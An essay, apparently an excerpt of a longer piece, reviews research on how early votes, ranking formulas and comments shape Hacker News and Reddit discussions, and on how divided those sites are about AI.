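Headlines are a sensible way to decide what to read, since a mistake only wastes a few minutes or means missing an article. It is much riskier to judge from them how likely AI is to cause human extinction, because someone who never opens the article won't find out that its headline was about the blip.

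It is unclear how long any of these impressions lasts. Anspach and colleagues tested people right after showing them the feed, and the researchers in the wine experiment also asked their questions in the same session. Neither experiment shows whether a wrong idea lasts longer when the next day's headlines repeat it.

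## What do the first votes and comments do to a discussion and its readers?

The score and comments on a Hacker News or Reddit link depend partly on who votes and comments first. Experiments and voting data show fairly clearly that early votes affect how many more votes a story or comment gets. Comments can also affect readers, but nobody seems to have measured how much of that effect comes from the first comment. Nearly all of this evidence is about online behaviour in general. Some of it comes from Hacker News, but none of it separates stories about AI from the rest.

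### One random vote

Ordinary voting data can't easily show whether early votes matter, because a comment that gets early upvotes may simply be a good comment. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, avoided this problem by casting votes at random on a news aggregator. They can't name the site for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it works much like Reddit. Over five months, 101,281 comments each received a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no fake vote.

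When a comment was given a fake upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if five in every hundred viewers would have upvoted a comment anyway, between six and seven would do so after the fake vote. This is herding, which means rating something up or down because earlier raters did.

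Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some people added their own downvotes, but others upvoted the comment, apparently to correct a rating they thought was unfair. According to Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores.

Herding also depended on the topic. MIT News reports that upvotes led to more upvotes on stories filed under politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those filed under IT, economics, fun or general news. A story about a new AI model would presumably go under IT and a story about an AI law under politics, so it isn't obvious which result applies to AI stories.

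A fake upvote could raise a comment's score in two ways. It could draw attention to the comment and bring in more votes of every kind, which would raise the score because most votes on the site were upvotes. Or it could make people judge the comment more favorably. Muchnik and colleagues found signs of both. Taylor explains that the fake votes brought in more voters, but there was little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter, and the same groups of users gave a larger proportion of upvotes than they otherwise would have.

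That is a change in people's opinion of a comment, not necessarily in their opinion of its subject.

### Why Reddit gave a different answer

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Another program did the same with the newest comment on whichever post was rising fastest. Some votes came immediately and others up to an hour later. The researchers recorded the final scores after four days and subtracted their own votes.

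| Where the random vote went | Effect of an upvote on the final score | Effect of a downvote on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | +25% | None overall |
| Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments | No reliable change in the average | −37% |

The effects behind these averages were very uneven. Most Reddit posts in the experiment finished with a score of 2 or less, whether or not they got a random vote, and the extra upvote mattered mainly for the few that became popular. Upvoted posts were about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000 than posts that got no random vote. A random downvote didn't reduce a post's chance of getting a very high score.

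A random upvote probably helps a Reddit comment a little, but not enough to show up in the mean score, which a few very large scores can distort. In tests that compare the whole range of scores, upvoted comments tended to finish slightly higher than untouched ones.

The comment data also have a problem. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or nothing, so the 96,486 comments should have split into groups of about 32,000, give or take a few hundred. Instead, 35,704 got an upvote, 31,830 got a downvote and 28,952 got nothing. Chance wouldn't produce a gap that large, so either the assignment went wrong or comments dropped out of the data unevenly. (The paper's text gives a total of 128,316, which matches the sum if the downvoted comments are counted twice.) The three groups of posts are almost equal in size, so the results for posts are more trustworthy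 than the 37% drop for comments.

If the drop is real, the way the two sites rank comments could explain why downvotes did lasting damage on Reddit but not on the unnamed site. That site listed comments by time, according to Glenski and Weninger, so a fake vote changed a comment's score but not its position. People who thought a downvote was unfair could still see the comment and upvote it. Reddit's default order depends on votes, and Reddit shows only the top 200 comments unless a reader asks for more. A single downvote on a new comment can push it below its neighbours or out of sight, leaving few readers to see and upvote it.

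Ranking may also explain why upvoted comments gained so little on Reddit. The program picked comments on posts that were just becoming popular, when many of the comments were probably visible already. Reddit also ranks a reply only against other replies to the same comment, so an extra point often won't move it far. Glenski and Weninger didn't record where each comment stood on the page, so they couldn't test this explanation.

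Friendship is another possible explanation. The unnamed site let people mark each other as friends, which Reddit users mostly don't do, and the sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that friends seemed to be the ones correcting downvotes. The ranking explanation is more convincing insofar as it also fits the results for posts, where Reddit's order depends on votes and upvotes did help. Settling the matter would take an experiment that randomized both the votes and the sorting method on one site.

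Hacker News is closer to Reddit because it orders comments by votes. So its users may not correct an unfair early downvote on a good comment about AI.

A vote on a Reddit post had about the same effect whether it came immediately or an hour later, but the effect of a vote on a comment faded with delay. After half an hour to an hour, the effect on comments was weak or undetectable in most of the tests.

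### What an early vote is worth on Hacker News

Glenski and Weninger think upvoted posts gained mostly because more people saw them. That would make the gain largely position bias, the extra attention an item gets from its place in a list, whatever its quality. Hacker News once published its code, so we can estimate how much an early vote moves a story there.

Many programmers know the ranking formula in the version that amix (2013), in *Hacker's news ranking algorithm*, posted:

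score = (P − 1) / (T + 2)^1.8

P is the story's points and T is its age in hours. Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. A story with ten points scores about 1.25 (9/3^1.8) after one hour and about 0.50 (9/5^1.8) after three.

This version is a simplification. *How Hacker News ranking algorithm works* (2015) prints the site's code and then reduces it to the same formula, but the code has another exponent, as Shirriff (2013) shows in *How Hacker News ranking really works*:

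score = (P − 1)^0.8 / (T + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Without penalties, the story with ten points now scores about 0.80 after one hour and 0.32 after three. It still loses 60% of its score in those two hours, because the extra exponent applies only to the points. But the exponent makes it harder for a story that gains points slowly to catch up. To match a one-hour-old story with ten points, a three-hour-old story needs 24 points under the simplified formula and 30 under the published one.

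The exponent also makes early votes count much more than late ones. Going from two points to three raises a story's score by 74%, while going from 100 points to 101 raises it by 0.8%. Upvotes from two friends just after a story is submitted can therefore improve its rank more than dozens of votes later in the day.

It is less certain that Hacker News still uses these numbers. Its FAQ gives no exponents, and the site can change them without telling anyone. It has done so before, since *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) compares two versions of the code, and the older one had an exponent of 1.4 for age and none for points. Shirriff tested the formula by recording the top 60 stories every minute for several days in 2013. Most stories ranked where the formula predicted, and the exceptions were consistently lower, which suggested penalties. Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking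 formula for Hacker News*, based on data from around 2023, gives the same exponents as Shirriff, 0.8 and 1.8. So the formula is probably still a good guide to how an early vote affects a story's rank, but not to the exact rank of any story in 2026.

The penalties can easily outweigh the votes. Shirriff estimated that about 20% of front-page stories had one. The most relevant to AI is the penalty for controversy. In 2013, it seemed to apply once a story had at least 40 comments and more comments than upvotes. One story fell from fifth place to 22nd when it got its 40th comment. If the site still does something similar, a bitter argument about whether AI will kill everyone could push the story off the front page.

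Reddit is less severe about arguments, at least on r/popular, a feed of trending posts from across the site. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded this feed every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed 10,000 posts. They compared posts that had been in similar positions with similar activity, and estimated that getting more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by about 11%. Moving up at least one place then raised the rate of new comments by 8%, and moving up at least five places raised it by 10%. Comments lift a post, and a higher position brings more comments. (Nobody assigned the positions at random, so the estimates depend on how well the matching worked.)

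Subreddits had their own formula when Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, studied them:

score = log(upvotes − downvotes) − age/750

Age is in minutes and the logarithm is base 10. The first few votes matter a great deal here too, because going from 1 net upvote to 10 adds as much to the score as going from 10 to 100. Either increase offsets 12.5 hours of age.

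### How much luck is left in the end

A ranking formula shows how votes move a story but not how much the move affects its final score, which Stoddard estimated using a natural experiment on Hacker News. He selected stories that entered the site's main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. The formula made no distinction between these stories, so where each one started depended mostly on what else was on the site at the time. Some started on the front page and others on the second or third page.

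Stories that started on the front page finished with an average of 57 upvotes, compared with 20 for those that started on the second page and 4 for those on the third. The medians were 35, 5 and 4. After Stoddard adjusted for the day and time of submission, the front-page advantage was 57 upvotes. The paper doesn't explain why this adjusted gap is bigger than any of the raw gaps, so the medians may be a better guide to what happened to a typical story. The advantage is large by any of these measures, and very few people look at the second page.

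In newer data from Social Protocols, the story in first place on Hacker News gets about 10.2% of all upvotes while it is there, compared with 2.4% for the story in tenth place and 0.4% for the story in 40th. Better stories tend to rank higher, so position doesn't explain the whole difference. But Social Protocols also describes a story that people submitted three times in two days. The first two submissions got six upvotes between them, and the third got 437.

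One might conclude that the front page is a lottery. Stoddard found that it isn't, at least among stories that get some attention. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if the same number of people saw every article, with no scores or comment counts to influence them. He then estimated it from the votes each article received in successive ten-minute periods:

expected votes = exp(p + q + a × age + b × log(score))

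Here p depends on the article's position, q is the article's own appeal, and a and b account for the effects of its age and current score. Because q stays the same as the article moves up and down, the model can separate the article's appeal from the effect of its position.

The correlation between an article's estimated quality and its final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on five large subreddits. A correlation of 1 would mean that the articles ranked in the same order by quality and by popularity. Mediocre articles rarely became the most popular, and very good ones rarely scored low.

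Because nobody knows the true quality of Hacker News stories, Stoddard tested his estimation method on data from MusicLab, an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Watts in which people downloaded songs by unknown artists. Some participants saw the songs ranked by popularity, and others saw them in random order without download counts. Stoddard's model used the first group's data to predict the songs' relative popularity in the second group, and its predictions were about right.

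Still, the 0.80 is probably somewhat too high. The model estimates quality from the same votes that make up the final score, so if twenty of an author's colleagues upvote a story, both the estimate and the score go up. The model also leaves out the stories that early luck hurts most. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, but only about 1,500 reached the main ranking, and most of the rest disappeared before they had enough votes to analyse. Some of them may have been excellent. Stoddard cites earlier research in which more than half of the popular images on Reddit were reposts, many of which nobody had noticed the first time.

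Votes seem to sort stories fairly well once they get attention, but early luck has a lot to do with which stories get it. For an AI safety paper from an unknown researcher, that luck probably matters more than the sorting. A famous lab's announcement will get attention regardless, since many people will submit it and many more will look out for it.

"Quality" in Stoddard's sense means appeal to voters, regardless of accuracy. In the Reddit click data, most votes came from people who hadn't opened the link, so an exciting but completely wrong title about AGI could have very high quality by this definition.

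### Early comments get more votes

Comments also have a first-mover effect, gaining votes and influence by coming early. The evidence is observational, but it comes from sites that work in quite different ways.

Risch and Krestel (2020), in *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, analysed 61 million comments on the Guardian's website. Earlier comments got more upvotes and replies on average. The Guardian listed comments oldest first, so upvotes didn't move a comment up the page. Early comments probably did better because most readers never went past the first page of comments.

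On Reddit, votes affect the order in which comments appear. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) examined about 3.16 million comments on 96,123 posts in Reddit's mental health communities and found that earlier comments tended to get more upvotes. Some of that is inevitable, because an early comment has more time to collect votes. To see how much, the researchers simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and picked at random from the comments already there. Early comments did well in the simulation too, but not as well as they did on Reddit.

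Ye and colleagues suggest that the rest of the advantage comes from ranking, because early comments get votes, move up and then get more votes. They also note that Reddit puts the older comment first when two are tied, and ties are very common. This explanation is plausible, but real voters don't arrive at a steady rate. If most come in the first few hours, early comments would do better than in the simulation even if ranking had no effect.

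The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4, rate every comment for qualities such as relevance, clarity and empathy. Comments from the first half hour got lower ratings than those from the next half hour. The most upvoted tenth of comments on a post rated slightly worse on average than the next tenth, and the correlation between rank and quality across all comments was very weak (magnitude 0.08). These results are much less encouraging than Stoddard's, but the two studies defined quality differently. Stoddard measured what voters like, while GPT-4 rated how helpful a comment would be to someone in distress, which may not be what voters wanted.

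For a comment on an AI paper, accuracy matters most, and early comments are likely to be inaccurate. If someone submits a sixty-page paper at noon, anyone who comments by 12:10 either knew the paper already or hasn't read it. A careful reader might comment three hours later, when the discussion may have settled on some other point.

Hacker News may give that reader a better chance than Reddit, because it ranks comments the same way as stories, with a ranking score that falls as the comment ages. If the exponents are also the same, a three-hour-old comment with ten points scores 0.32, and a ten-minute-old comment needs only three points to beat it. But someone has to find the new comment and upvote it, and by then many readers will have left the thread.

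### Trust in the article

It is easier to measure how comments affect votes than how they affect readers. Suppose an article reports a survey in which researchers expect AGI by 2040, and the top comment is "Experts have been saying 20 years away for 60 years." A reader might trust the article less, conclude that most people on Hacker News are sceptical about AGI, or push back their own forecast, say from 2040 to 2060. Any of these can happen without the others, and experiments on comments often measure only one or two of them.

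There is quite a lot of evidence that comments affect trust in an article. *Comments and Credibility* (Naab, Heinbach et al., 2020) found that critical comments made a news article seem less credible. *Journalistic quality in the eye of the beholder* (Eder, Pohl and Sehl, 2025) tracked readers' eye movements on articles with comments underneath. Negative comments got more attention, while positive comments improved ratings of some aspects of the article, such as its transparency.

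Eder and colleagues also review earlier experiments. In one, comments that praised an article for having no errors made readers think it was more accurate and also more impartial, though the comments hadn't mentioned impartiality. In another, rude comments lowered the perceived quality of an article mainly when it came from a little-known news brand, and the presence of any comments lowered it somewhat. If the result about rude comments holds for AI research, a nasty thread would lower readers' opinion of an unknown blogger's argument about AI risk more than their opinion of the same argument in a major newspaper.

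Readers who lose trust in an article because of a comment may be right to, since the comment may point out a real flaw. But they may not be able to tell a good objection from a bad one. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* describes experiments in the UK, Germany and Italy in which comments correcting a post made people less likely to believe false news, but also less likely to believe real news. "This is just hype" is a very common comment under AI stories, and it may well lower trust in sound stories as well as unsound ones.

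### The sense of what others think

A thread also shapes what readers think public opinion is. Han (2025), in *Commenters and lurkers*, tested whether this matters more to people who only read comments (lurkers) than to people who write them. She showed 1,066 South Koreans a news story with a liberal or conservative slant, followed by six comments. The comments were all liberal, all conservative, evenly mixed, or about an unrelated topic such as the weather.

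The comments had more influence on lurkers (people who read but don't comment), who took them as a sign of public opinion. Commenters were more influenced by the story's slant, from which they learned where their preferred party stood. Han suggests that influence therefore passes from the news to commenters, and from commenters to lurkers.

Lurkers far outnumber commenters. In surveys that Han cites, 78% of Americans said they read comments and 29% said they write them; in Germany the figures were 69% and 14%. So if her results carry over to Hacker News, most of its readers are the kind of people who infer public opinion from a thread.

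The other half of the chain may apply less well to AI timelines, because it depends on people following their party's position, and it is often unclear what that position would be. A commenter on Hacker News may take cues from elsewhere, such as a favourite researcher or a general feeling about the tech industry.

Han also cites earlier research in which comments shaped people's impressions of public opinion more than likes and similar counts did. This suggests that a comment's text affects readers' sense of what others think more than its score does. Scores still have an indirect effect on Reddit and Hacker News, where they help determine which comments people read.

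Some governments have believed that comments are influential. Han reports that before South Korea's 2012 presidential election, the country's intelligence service ran 30 teams to post comments in support of the ruling conservatives. This isn't evidence that the comments had any effect.

### The reader's own opinion

Experimental results are more mixed on whether comments change readers' own opinions. *Influence of social media comments on opinions about news* describes two preregistered studies, whose plans were committed to in advance. In these studies, 220 Americans and 220 Germans saw real headlines about current issues, with real comments, in a copy of Facebook's layout. In both countries, people's opinions moved towards the view in the comments. The shift was larger when people had weak attitudes to begin with or weren't confident in their first answer.

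*The processing and evaluation of news content on social media* reports a similar experiment on a website made to look like Facebook. Negative comments gave people a more negative opinion of the news and made them less willing to share it, even when positive comments appeared alongside. One hostile comment in an otherwise friendly thread might therefore have a disproportionate effect on readers, though the experiment didn't test that exact case.

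In *User comments and public opinion*, an eye-tracking study with 197 participants, just over 40% read the comments, and reading them had no effect on how people evaluated the article. The best predictor of people's evaluations was what they already thought about the topic.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The eye-tracking study measured how people evaluated an article, while the preregistered studies measured opinions about the news itself. Participants in the eye-tracking study could read the article and ignore the comments, as most of them did, whereas those in the preregistered studies had only a headline and the comments to go on. About 80 people in the eye-tracking study read the comments, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

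The preregistered studies, though, may overstate how much comments sway people in ordinary life. Participants gave an opinion, saw some comments and could then revise it, and some may have guessed that the researchers wanted to see whether they would. It seems most likely that comments can sway readers who have no firm view, and that many people either don't read comments or already have a firm view.

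Despite their artificial setting, the preregistered studies are still the better match for someone who reads a headline and some comments but not the article. Comments had the most influence when people had only a vague idea of the answer, and many people have only a vague idea of when AGI might arrive. Comments could move a newcomer's timeline quite easily, though probably not that of someone who has argued about it for ten years. This is a guess, because none of these studies asked about AI.

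The experiment closest to the subject of AI risk is about nanotechnology, another new technology. Anderson and colleagues (2014) had people read the same balanced news report with invented comments underneath, but some people saw comments that were rude and included name-calling. Dominique Brossard and Dietram Scheufele, two of the researchers, wrote that people's views of the technology's potential risks "differed significantly depending only on the tone" of the comments, as quoted in Techdirt's *Tone Of Comments Affects Perception Of Online Article's Content* (2013). Knowing more about science didn't protect people from this effect, according to the New Statesman.

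The experiment is good evidence that the tone of a discussion can affect how people see a technology's risks, but the quoted sentence doesn't show that rude comments make people more afraid of technology. People's views could differ because everyone became more worried, or because some became more worried and others less, and those would mean very different things for a thread about AI. Few people had strong opinions about nanotechnology, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about how a rude argument over AI affects people who have been hearing about AI for years.

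### The first comment by itself

These experiments on readers varied comments as a group rather than the first one alone, so they can show that a set of comments has an effect but not whether the top comment is responsible for most of it. Han varied all six comments. In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, participants saw five comments that all expressed belief in a headline or five that all expressed doubt. The nanotechnology experiment changed the tone of a group of comments.

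The remarks people add when they share an article are similar to first comments. Anspach and Carlson (2020), in *What to Believe?*, studied these remarks because they appear with the preview of an article that few people will open, and may challenge or distort its content. But a friend's remark on Facebook comes from someone the reader knows, unlike the top comment on Hacker News, which is usually by a stranger.

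Muchnik and colleagues, and Glenski and Weninger, experimentally changed the votes on real comments, but they didn't ask anyone's opinion on the subject being discussed. There is good evidence that an early vote can change which comments people see, and some evidence that comments can change what people think, but these findings come from different studies with different participants.

A direct test of comment order would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a real thread about an AI forecast with, say, ten comments, and randomly choose whether each reader gets the most sceptical or the most alarmed comment first. Both groups would get the same ten comments, so any difference in the AGI dates they gave afterwards would come from the order. A third group could get the thread without the top comment, to show how much that comment matters wherever it appears. Participants would need to be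 free to stop reading whenever they liked, because the top comment probably has most of its influence on readers who never get to the second.

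## How divided are Hacker News and Reddit about AI?

Hacker News is clearly divided about AI, but it is hard to tell how evenly. Its users upvote AI tools as well as posts attacking those tools, and people on both sides complain that the site is biased against them. Three large studies of Reddit measure division over politics and the news, so they show how opposing camps behave there in general but not what users think of AI.

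Polarization is the division of a group into opposed camps. It can be ideological, when the camps hold opposite positions, or affective, when they dislike each other. A programmer who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2130 are far apart ideologically but may still like each other.

### Why studies of Reddit seem to disagree

Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, used 5.1 billion Reddit comments from 2005 to 2018 to place about 10,000 subreddits on a scale from left to right. They looked at who commented where, not at what the comments said. Two subreddits are similar by this measure if they attract the same sort of users, so one that shares far more commenters with r/Conservative than with r/democrats is placed on the right. The results matched how openly partisan subreddits describe themselves.

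Political users tended to comment in subreddits on their own side. The most left-wing subreddits hosted only 8% of Reddit's political discussion, but people who commented there made 44% of their political comments in left-wing subreddits. For the right, the figures were 16% and 62%.

Waller and Anderson found little sign that Reddit pushes its users to extremes. The share of political activity in far-left and far-right subreddits rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016, but new users drove a disproportionate amount of the change, and all of it came from the right. Before 2016, no more than 3.3% of users moved substantially towards either extreme over a year, and even at the peak in November 2016 only 11.3% had done so. How long someone had been active on Reddit made no difference to how extreme their activity was.

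If AI follows the same pattern, a subreddit can become much gloomier about AI without changing anyone's mind, simply because gloomier people join it.

*No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021) seems to contradict all this. It examines 2016 discussions on r/politics, the largest political subreddit. The study identified 27,012 Trump supporters and 4,206 Clinton supporters by checking who had also posted in the candidates' own subreddits, then looked at who replied to whom. Clinton supporters addressed 72% of their replies to Trump supporters, compared with the 66% expected if politics made no difference. Trump supporters addressed 38% of theirs to Clinton supporters, compared with an expected 34%.

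So both sides talked to their opponents slightly more than chance would predict. They were also a little less friendly to them than to their own side. On a tone scale from −1 to 1, Clinton supporters' replies averaged 0.058 to each other and 0.011 to Trump supporters. De Francisci Morales and his colleagues warn that such exchanges might increase polarization, since people sometimes respond to opposing arguments by holding their own views more firmly.

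Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, compared Reddit with Facebook, Twitter and Gab, a network popular with the far right. They defined an echo chamber as having two ingredients: opinions that split into opposing camps, and users who mostly interact with people who agree with them. Facebook and Twitter had both. Reddit and Gab did not, which the researchers suggest may be because Facebook-style feeds favour content that fits a user's preferences. (Two of the researchers also worked on the r/politics study, so the two results aren't fully independent.)

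This definition misses communities where nearly everyone agrees. Gab passed the test because nearly everyone on it leaned right, so there was no second camp to avoid, but most people would call that an echo chamber. Cinelli and his colleagues also examined Reddit one subreddit at a time, so a subreddit where everyone agreed couldn't fail the test either. One of the subreddits they examined, r/The_Donald, banned dissenters.

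The studies are compatible because they measured different things. A Trump supporter might write sixty comments among friends in r/The_Donald and forty in r/politics, mostly arguing with Democrats. Waller and Anderson would record someone who spends most of their time with allies. De Francisci Morales and his colleagues would see only the forty comments in r/politics and record someone who seeks out opponents.

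Opinion about AI on Reddit could easily work the same way. Subreddits such as r/singularity, r/MachineLearning and r/technology might each have their own consensus, while their members argue when they meet elsewhere. Waller and Anderson's method could test this, because it works for any scale with two clear ends. A researcher would choose an enthusiastic subreddit and a hostile one on similar topics, then see where the others fall between them. But Waller and Anderson's data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and even with newer data, a scale based on where people comment would not show what they believe about extinction.

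### AI stories on Hacker News

Hacker News has no subreddits, so researchers have mostly counted its stories. beekthos found that the share of new submissions with "AI" in the title first passed 1% in October 2016, 5% in February 2023 and 10% in May 2025. It peaked at 15.9% in February 2026. When the count also includes terms such as "LLM", "GPT" and the names of AI companies, the share is 21.9% for 2026 up to August, compared with 16.1% for 2025. AI is most common in "Show HN" posts, where people share things they have made.

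AI makes up a larger share of the top stories on the front page than of new submissions. The August article about the front page put AI's share of the leading stories in February at about 40%, a figure that includes AI-written stories on other subjects. Votes probably explain some of the gap, but an upvote doesn't necessarily mean the voter likes AI.

Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the firm Fractal, tried to separate praise from criticism in Hacker News stories about AI. According to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025), he collected 24,910 stories that had reached the site's top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. The negative share of AI stories rose from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 36% in the second and 42% in the third, the highest since ChatGPT came out. According to FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, Perkel used a small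 language model, GPT-5-mini, and 52% of the AI stories were positive overall.

Gizmodo reported 337 AI stories in the top ten for the third quarter of 2025 when the quarter was only half over. Perkel's collection averages about ten stories a day, so 337 in 46 days would mean that AI took around 70% of the places, which is hard to believe. A user who counted the front page when Perkel's post appeared found six AI stories out of 30. If 337 was a projection for the whole quarter, AI's share would be about 36%, which fits the later counts much better.

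Dubach (2026), in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, ran automatic classifiers on 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments across all topics, and they labeled nearly 65% negative. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points, 27% more than the average of 28 for all posts.

The overall average of 28 points includes the negative posts, so the gap between negative posts and the rest must be much larger than the gap between 35.6 and 28. If 65% of posts are negative and average 35.6 points, the other 35% average only about 14.

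This doesn't show that a gloomy title wins votes. As Dubach points out, controversial subjects may attract both criticism and attention, and nobody randomly varied the titles here, as Upworthy did with its headlines. Dubach also suspects that his classifier leans towards "negative". He tried five others and they leaned the same way, but all six could share the same fault. For example, they could all plausibly mark "How to kill a frozen process" as negative.

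Hacker News is 65% negative overall, while 52% of its AI stories are positive. These results are very weak evidence that AI is one of the site's more cheerful subjects, because Perkel and Dubach used different models on different samples.

### What "negative" means

Perkel started his project after what he called a "pretty negative" post reached the top of Hacker News. The post asked readers to stop treating a future full of language models as inevitable and to consider whether they wanted it. When Perkel's results appeared on the site, several users objected to his calling the post negative. One read the post and thought the post was fair. Another suggested that Perkel meant "negative" only in the technical sense used in sentiment analysis.

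Even if everyone agreed on which stories were negative, the label would say very little about AI risk or timelines. Consider four invented titles:

| Title | Likely label | What the writer probably expects |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will kill us all" | Negative | Very powerful AI, perhaps soon |
| "AI is a bubble and it's about to burst" | Negative | Slower progress than the companies promise |
| "This coding assistant deleted my files" | Negative | Could be anything |
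| "New model solves a famous open problem" | Positive | Fast progress, which may be wonderful or terrifying |

The first two writers disagree about nearly everything, but a sentiment count classes both as negative. If both kinds of title became more common, the negative share would rise while opinion about timelines became more divided. The rise from 27% to 42% in Perkel's count could come from growing fear, growing boredom or a run of buggy products.

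Individual commenters don't fit neatly into two camps either. One programmer in a June 2026 thread was sceptical of AI's abilities but alarmed by how people would use it. He was sure that language models don't reason at all, so he thought it "incredibly dangerous" to replace doctors and lawyers with them. Another user was happy that AI could help a friend in plastics manufacturing replace an unwieldy spreadsheet, but deeply annoyed by a colleague who wanted to add a chatbot to their product.

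### Why each side thinks the site is against it

The June thread began when Ekami, a software engineer with more than 20 years' experience, asked other users in an *Ask HN* post why "the HN crowd" was so anti-AI. Ekami said that for six months, hardly a day had passed without a popular story about AI writing bad code. But another user has asked why Reddit is so negative about AI when Hacker News is fairly open to it.

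Daniel Gackle, who moderates Hacker News under the name dang, replied that the site is "simply divided", as society is. He said that whenever users split into two sides, each side believes the site is against it, and that this was perhaps the most consistent pattern he had seen there.

He explains this by saying that people notice comments they dislike more often than comments they agree with, and that the disliked ones leave a stronger impression. An AI enthusiast and an AI critic can therefore read the same thread and both feel outnumbered. Psychologists call a similar pattern in reactions to news coverage the hostile media effect. The more strongly someone feels, the more biased the site will seem to them, and two or three nasty comments may be enough to make that impression permanent. In one case, a person trying to prove how vile Hacker News is cited a reply that had come from Twitter.

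According to dang, a Hacker News moderator, the site's lack of subreddits makes this worse because people keep running into their opponents. So a site where the camps mix might feel more hostile than one where they keep to separate forums.

The comments under Perkel's post fit this account. In the copy on the mirror site frontpage, one user complained that criticizing AI gets you downvoted, while two others said that praising it does. A fourth, who had written quite a few comments against AI, reported getting more upvotes than downvotes.

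The argument has two problems, though. A moderator mostly hears from people who feel mistreated, since those who find the site fair have little reason to write in. The argument also can't show how evenly the site is divided. If 900 users disliked AI and 100 loved it, both groups would still notice hostile comments more than friendly ones and complain of bias, but the 100 would have a much better case.

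As evidence that Hacker News isn't simply anti-AI, dang pointed to another thread on the front page that day, which asked users when generative AI first amazed them. They described fixing a furnace, lowering an electricity bill and porting an astronomy app from an old Nokia phone. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025), which examined how Hacker News received AI developers' own projects, also offers some evidence of enthusiasm. Some of the strongest reactions came from people who had tried a project and liked it, and well-received projects attracted more activity from other programmers soon afterwards.

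The two June threads appeared on the same site in the same week, but their moods were very different. dang thinks a title alone is sometimes enough to bring out one side or the other. This matters to anyone who reads only one thread, because the title affects who comments.

### Has the argument become more personal?

A user called johnfn agreed that Hacker News is divided but thought the division over AI was of a different kind. He had shared projects there for more than ten years without trouble, but when he shared things he had built with AI, people called him inexperienced and unintelligent and his hobby project embarrassing. When he was a zealous fan of the programming language TypeScript years earlier, plenty of users attacked the language but none attacked him.

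He objected to the claim that only an inexperienced person could hold his view, not to hostility in general. He said he enjoyed being told he was completely wrong, with sources. He wanted moderators to be just as strict with AI enthusiasts who tell others they will soon be obsolete.

In the terms used above, johnfn was describing affective polarization, while the headline counts at best measure something closer to ideological polarization, so dang's argument doesn't really answer him. A tendency to notice hostile comments would have applied to TypeScript too, and johnfn says he noticed those comments and remembers them well. When pressed, dang accepted that some topics are more divisive than others, which he explained by saying that more people have strong feelings about AI than about TypeScript. That seems right, but it gives no reason to think johnfn imagined the insults, and it explains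 why they might have increased.

The main weakness of johnfn's case is that it is one person's experience. Another user thought Hacker News had been at least as harsh during the cryptocurrency craze, when people asked why the site was so anti-crypto, though a reply called the comparison a false equivalence. People also have an obvious reason to be angrier about AI than about a programming language like TypeScript, because AI could take their jobs. Several users in the thread said this was behind the anger.

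Researchers could settle much of this by taking random comments from old threads about TypeScript and cryptocurrency and recent threads about AI, then having people mark the ones that insult another user. The samples would need to include comments that moderators had removed, because stricter moderation could otherwise hide an increase in insults. To test dang's claim, researchers could show the same comments to AI enthusiasts and AI critics and ask each group what share was hostile to its side.

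### A few people can write most of a thread

Some users in the June thread blamed a handful of people for most of the unpleasantness. One said that he hides the comments of anyone who is rude, and that this quickly makes the site pleasant. Another suspected that a few extreme opponents of AI were flagging stories, which would make the site look more hostile than it is.

Evidence from Reddit makes this plausible. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016) covered almost 100,000 people who had named a presidential candidate in a comment over three months. Six in ten did so only once, while a quarter did so three or more times. Of that quarter, about one in five left more than ten such comments, and nearly half commented in three or more subreddits. The frequent commenters were also more likely to have had a comment voted down (36%, compared with 15% overall),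 although posting more gives others more chances to downvote.

A few angry people who comment often can make a whole thread look angry. Suppose 100 people comment on an AI story. Ninety of them leave one polite comment each, and the other ten leave ten furious comments each. Then 100 of the 190 comments, or 53%, are furious, though only 10% of the people are. A sentiment classifier would correctly label most of the comments negative, but anyone who concluded that most commenters are negative would be badly wrong.

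This would fit both sides of the June argument. The insults johnfn received could be real and more common than before, and dang could still be right that most of the site isn't hostile. But Pew's data are about an election, and the busiest commenters on AI could just as well be enthusiasts with something to sell as angry users. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted that a post defending AI coding tools had drawn 695 comments on Hacker News in two hours. That count shows how much people wanted to argue, but not how many people wrote the comments or which side they took.

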